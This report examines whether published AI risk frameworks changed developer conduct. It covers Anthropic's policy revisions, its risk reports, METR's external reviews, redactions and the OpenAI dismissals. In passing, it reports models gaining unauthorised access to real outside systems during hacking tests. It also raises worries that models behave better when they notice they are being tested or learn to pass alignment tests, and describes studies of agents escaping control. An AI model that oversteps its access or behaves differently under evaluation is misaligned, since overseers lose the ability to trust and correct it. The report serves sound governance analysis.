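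The Commission got a quicker result by enforcing the duty to assess a risk before acting. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave users points for watching videos. Platforms must assess a new feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on the risks the platform poses. The Commission opened a case because TikTok had not submitted an assessment. It was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, and it threatened to suspend the rewards programme. TikTok paused the programme within days and in August made a binding commitment to withdraw it from the EU.

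In July 2025 the Commission also reached a preliminary finding against the online marketplace Temu, partly because its risk assessment relied on general information about the industry instead of details about its own marketplace. Officials could check the assessment through test purchases, which turned up illegal products such as unsafe baby toys. An AI regulator could similarly rerun a developer's tests if it had access to the model.

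## Have published risk assessments changed what AI developers do?

Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. It has revised the framework eight times and now also publishes risk reports, so it has a longer record to examine than any other AI developer.

Finding out what caused each change is harder. Anthropic can't be compared with an otherwise identical company that kept its policy private, and much of what outsiders know about the company's reasons comes from its own staff. The order of events helps rule out some causes. Unless the company was acting in anticipation, a new law can't have caused a change made a year earlier, and publication can't have caused a repair made before outsiders knew of the fault.

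### Safeguards built to keep a promise

Anthropic's original policy consisted mainly of if-then promises. For example, if a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the company would not release it without stricter safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic began using one set of these safeguards, called ASL-3. It included filters that block dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and better security against model theft.

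When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy, it credited the old one with leading it to build stronger safeguards, particularly the filters. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says researchers gave the filters priority largely because the policy required models to be hard to trick. He says the work also needed help from many departments with other priorities, and people helped more readily because they knew the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without something very like the policy, although he isn't sure the goal deserved so much effort.

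Both accounts come from inside the company, but the timing supports them. No American law required the filters in May 2025, and competition gave Anthropic a reason to avoid them, because they sometimes block harmless requests and annoy paying customers. The EU's duties for developers of the most powerful models began that August, so Anthropic may partly have been preparing for them. Some other developers have introduced similar filters. Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, but those developers may have run similar tests and reached similar conclusions on their own.

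Anthropic might have adopted the filters under a private policy too. The best evidence that publication itself mattered comes from after May 2025, when Anthropic published a report on how its safeguards met ASL-3. According to Karnofsky, when staff later discussed changing the filters or exempting a customer from them, someone would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update to the report. The company could still make changes, but having to explain them made weakening a safeguard more trouble than leaving it alone.

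Publication did less to keep the standard itself from changing. Anthropic's public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) shows that on 14 May 2025, the month it put ASL-3 into effect, the company amended a footnote so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. Karnofsky says that some staff had thought the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access to the models, a level of protection he considers unrealistic in the time available. He may well be right, but outsiders who compared the two versions could do no more than observe that the company had relaxed the standard in the same month it declared that it had met it.

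In a similar but smaller episode in 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It began tracking the missing techniques and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. Both responses are reasonable, but only tracking the techniques made the testing stricter.

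### When crossing a threshold becomes expensive

ASL-3 turned out to be achievable at a reasonable cost. Anthropic had left the safeguards for higher levels largely undefined, but staff generally took them to include protection against government-backed hackers. The company cites a report from the research organisation RAND that found security against the most capable of these attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the capabilities that would require these safeguards within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without something close to a pause in development, potentially for years.

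This gave the company a strong reason not to find that a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky says he felt heavy pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. His account is evidence that staff felt this pressure, but it doesn't show that they gave in to it, since he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements.

Suppose testers think there is a 40% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means writing a longer report, they will probably declare it crossed to be safe. If it means a year without a new model while competitors release several, somebody senior will ask for more tests, and the evidence will be thin enough that the firm can easily decide the model is still below the threshold.

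On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it adopted a new policy without that threshold. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that crossing the old threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had found that it didn't have to.

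Karnofsky concludes that public goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. Anthropic now publishes a list of such goals, its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Within six weeks it had met two of them by launching some unconventional security research projects and writing an internal report on how changes in data retention could improve its safeguards. Work finished that quickly may have been nearly done when the goals were published, so this is weak evidence that publishing them sped it up.

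Under its old policy, Anthropic started from an acceptable level of risk, which it never stated as a number, and tried to work out which safeguards that level required. It now starts from what it can realistically do. This gives staff less reason to misjudge their models, but an achievable goal may be too modest to make the risk acceptable. The company has also given up the point at which an assessment would, at least on paper, have required it to stop.

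### The dropped promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic adopted a policy that no longer implied it would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Its earlier promise to pause had always come with exceptions. The company could amend its policy at any time, and Williams and Freund describe a footnote that would have let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

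Karnofsky defends the change mainly by arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little. He thinks some close competitors would treat it as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist because its evidence would probably be ambiguous. He gives the example of the ASL-3 safeguards, which Anthropic introduced because it could no longer make a good case that the biological risk was low. Nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused in that position would have trouble persuading anyone else to stop. He also argues that nobody can specify well in advance when a pause would help, and that it is better to drop an unworkable promise early than at the moment it applies. He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone could still be right one day.

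Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company won't honour. They value the new risk reports because no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal of danger, and they expect a report that admits the danger but justifies releasing the model to draw much less reaction. They also fear that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" in the meantime.

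The angriest critics accuse the company of breaking its promise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects evidence that employees had presented the promise as firm. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, told a critic that the conditions under which the company committed to pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Hubinger replies that he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change. Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy, but that people should hold it to account for having made the promise. Mowshowitz adds that people relied on the promise, and that breaking it will make it harder for developers and governments to trust one another later.

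The promise does not seem to have stopped any model while it was in force. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview, the powerful model mentioned earlier, without any such promise. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends its record by listing costly steps it took for safety, including its strict biological filters. Mowshowitz's summary of the list also includes the delay to Mythos. The loss of the promise may therefore have changed the company's behaviour less than it changed what outsiders can expect of it. The promise might still have had effects that outsiders can't see, such as discouraging a team from starting a project that would have crossed a threshold.

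SB 53 also led Anthropic to publish a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, because the law requires a developer to follow its published framework. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, complained that this document was weaker than Anthropic's main policy and contained no binding rules on how the company uses its models internally. Amodei defended both the document and the dropped promise as necessary for flexibility. Having separate documents for the regulator and the public lets a company be more ambitious in the public one, but it leaves the state with less to enforce.

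### What the risk reports brought to light

When Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating to "low" in August 2026, it thought the evidence could plausibly support the old rating too. It had not tied any particular action to that increase.

Over the next two months Anthropic did change some of its practices, but incidents of models misbehaving explain this better than the new rating does. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error, after a wave of these incidents. OpenAI slowed down without having raised a rating in a report like Anthropic's. Each company may also have found it easier to slow down because it could see the other doing so.

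Anthropic's own incidents became known in stages. On 30 July it disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Rep. Casar, an American congressman, asked in a follow-up letter whether the company could now affirm that these were the only ones.

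Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering transcripts to share with METR, the outside evaluator, noticed a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

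Anthropic found the fourth incident itself and had not yet published anything about it. The congressman's questions may have added some pressure, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic found the incident while searching for records it had to give METR.

The most serious disclosure in the August report may be that Anthropic ran contractor chats without its biological-weapons filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that this lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with those safeguards, until April 2026. The 133 million chats average about 400,000 a day. A contractor is presumably less likely than a member of the public to be a terrorist, but Anthropic had regarded these filters as one of the main achievements of its policy.

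Anthropic had not noticed the gap when it rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons in February. It later raised that rating retroactively, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Both Anthropic and any reader who trusted the February report would have been wrong about how well the safeguards worked. An assessor checking whether a filter blocks dangerous requests can easily forget to check that it is switched on everywhere.

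The gap closed four months before the public heard about it, so outside pressure can't have closed it. Staff might have looked harder because they had another report to write, but nobody has said so. Publication did let outsiders correct their view of the company. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind after reading this one. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but he was surprised that Anthropic revealed so many it could have kept quiet about.

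### METR's reviews

Anthropic has asked outsiders to check its risk assessments since a pilot in 2025. It let METR read the passages it had removed from the public version of the pilot report, asked whether removing them was appropriate, and made further edits in response to reviews (Anthropic, 2025). METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments in 2026 and accepted the company's rating each time, though with serious reservations.

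| Review | Subject | METR's view of the risk | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | Anthropic's tests might miss bad behaviour |
| May | Automated research, in the February report | Very low | The report's evidence was not enough to show this |
| October | Misalignment, in the August report | Low, as a best guess | Anthropic's methods might miss a higher risk |
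| November | Automated research, in the August report | Low | The models might already have crossed an early warning threshold |

The first two reviews led to changes in the text. In both cases METR published one review of the document it first received and another of a revised draft, and expected Anthropic to make similar revisions in public. The May review found, for example, that Anthropic had surveyed its staff about whether a model could automate research, and had counted skipped questions as "no" answers. METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too crude to provide much evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk* (2026) drew on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions about an earlier report, so the company had put some work into helping its reviewers.

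Neither review could have affected the decision to release Opus 4.6, because the model was already public. In its March review, METR (2026) wrote that it would have been less sure of its conclusion if people had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. It worried that models may behave better when they notice they are being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's tests had missed.

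The fourth hacking incident makes that reassurance look weaker, because a lack of known incidents is only reassuring if someone would have spotted them. The incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6 and took place in January, two months before the review, but nobody at Anthropic or METR knew about it until August. METR's statement was still accurate, since the incident happened in a test and not in public use.

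In May, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's "very low" rating if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. A company can rate a risk correctly using a poor method, and that method could produce the same rating for a later model that is dangerous.

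METR was more worried in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it could grow with each new model unless the safeguards also improve.

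METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. In the almost four months between those dates, Anthropic had released a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. An earlier finding would not have forced a pause because, according to Williams and Freund, the February policy committed Anthropic at this threshold to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap.

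### What the redactions hid

METR based its conclusions partly on material the public couldn't see. In March, METR (2026) had access to five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of its sabotage report. Anthropic said it had removed text that would make misuse easier, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public.

Such redactions can make a report look more reassuring than the full version. In October, Jurkovic and colleagues said that examples withheld from the public text led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report this conclusion but couldn't publish the examples.

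Anthropic redacted more in November. Alongside its review, METR published a broader study of how much AI was speeding up research at the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed which kinds of important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

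*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. A doubling caused by automation is one of the ways a model can cross the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's range runs from well below a doubling to well above it, so the missing evidence matters a good deal to anyone who wants to check whether the threshold was crossed.

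Competition is the most likely reason for this secrecy, but Anthropic also has a safety argument for it. If the evidence would help a careless rival build powerful models sooner, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was assessing. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material this argument covers and how much is ordinary trade secrets.

### Evaluators inside the company

METR's position has become stronger during 2026. When METR assessed Mythos 5.1 before the model's release, it worked without pay, had ten business days for testing, and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (METR, 2026). METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final text. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, but it did not do so or use its right to redact. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes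 after Anthropic's comments.

In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and called on every other frontier developer to do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessors, and that they would have company hardware and a place to work. Anthropic also gave up any veto over METR's risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* by the journalist 春夏冬 (2026). The November study shows that Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information.

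No law required this. Amodei presented it as a way for developers to verify one another's promises to slow down, so the summer's incidents and the race between companies were probably stronger reasons for it than any risk report. METR's earlier reviews may have helped by showing that a company could let an outsider criticise its reasoning without suffering serious harm.

Amodei compared the embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it checks, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties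 would often have to withdraw from an audit.

The most important difference between METR and a bank supervisor is authority. A bank can't ask its supervisor to leave after a bad report, and the supervisor can order it to hold more capital. METR can only publish its findings, and it needs Anthropic's permission to continue its reviews. Those reviews have been critical enough to suggest that METR isn't simply protecting its access, but it has not yet had to tell the public that a model Anthropic wants to sell is too dangerous.

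Cotra raises a different problem, which would remain even if METR were completely independent. An auditor needs clear claims and accepted methods for checking them, and AI developers have neither for the risk of losing control of their models. Their models may do well on alignment tests because training has taught them to pass such tests. Six people with full access to Anthropic's systems could confirm what the company did but not whether it was safe.

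### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

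The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

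Without the messages and the policies, an outsider can't tell who is right. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if the person meant well, but it can also use a secrecy rule to get rid of a critic. Whatever OpenAI intended, a researcher who hears about the case may check with a lawyer before answering an evaluator's next question. SB 53's whistleblower protections cover reports to the attorney general, among others, but don't obviously cover a conversation with a private organisation like METR.

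OpenAI has also given METR access, as part of a pilot study with Anthropic, Google and Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the study, which assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might escape control. It is encouraging that four competitors agreed to this without a legal duty, but their agreement does not show that they will act on the results.

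### Frameworks and ratings at other developers

Anthropic's largest effect may have been that other companies copied it. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count eleven companies in all that have followed it. But governments were also pressing for such frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish them, so many of those companies might have written one even if Anthropic had not.

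Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then required developers to have such frameworks. Karnofsky thinks it is much easier to pass a law that requires what companies already do than one that requires something new. If he is right, publishing a practice can lead to a law that changes competitors' conduct several years later, even if they ignored the practice at first. Laws may also require no more than companies already do voluntarily, which would help explain why none of these laws sets a maximum level of risk.

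Outside ratings have had less visible effect. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies on safety in its AI Safety Index, and SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks in the study described earlier, but there is little sign that either has changed what a company does. Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's study and replaced the framework soon afterwards. In its published reasons, Anthropic cited competitors, ambiguous evidence and slow governments but did not mention ratings, and Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year. The new policy still doesn't state a full risk tolerance, although every company had done badly on that part of the study.

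A better grade wouldn't be strong evidence that an index had influenced a company, either. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated policy for staff who report breaches of its safety rules, with more ways to report them. This would count in Anthropic's favor on an index that covers whistleblowing, but SB 53 had required large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel since January. To separate the effect of an index from the effect of the law, researchers could take the points that an index grades but no law requires, and check whether companies improved on them more often after the grading began.
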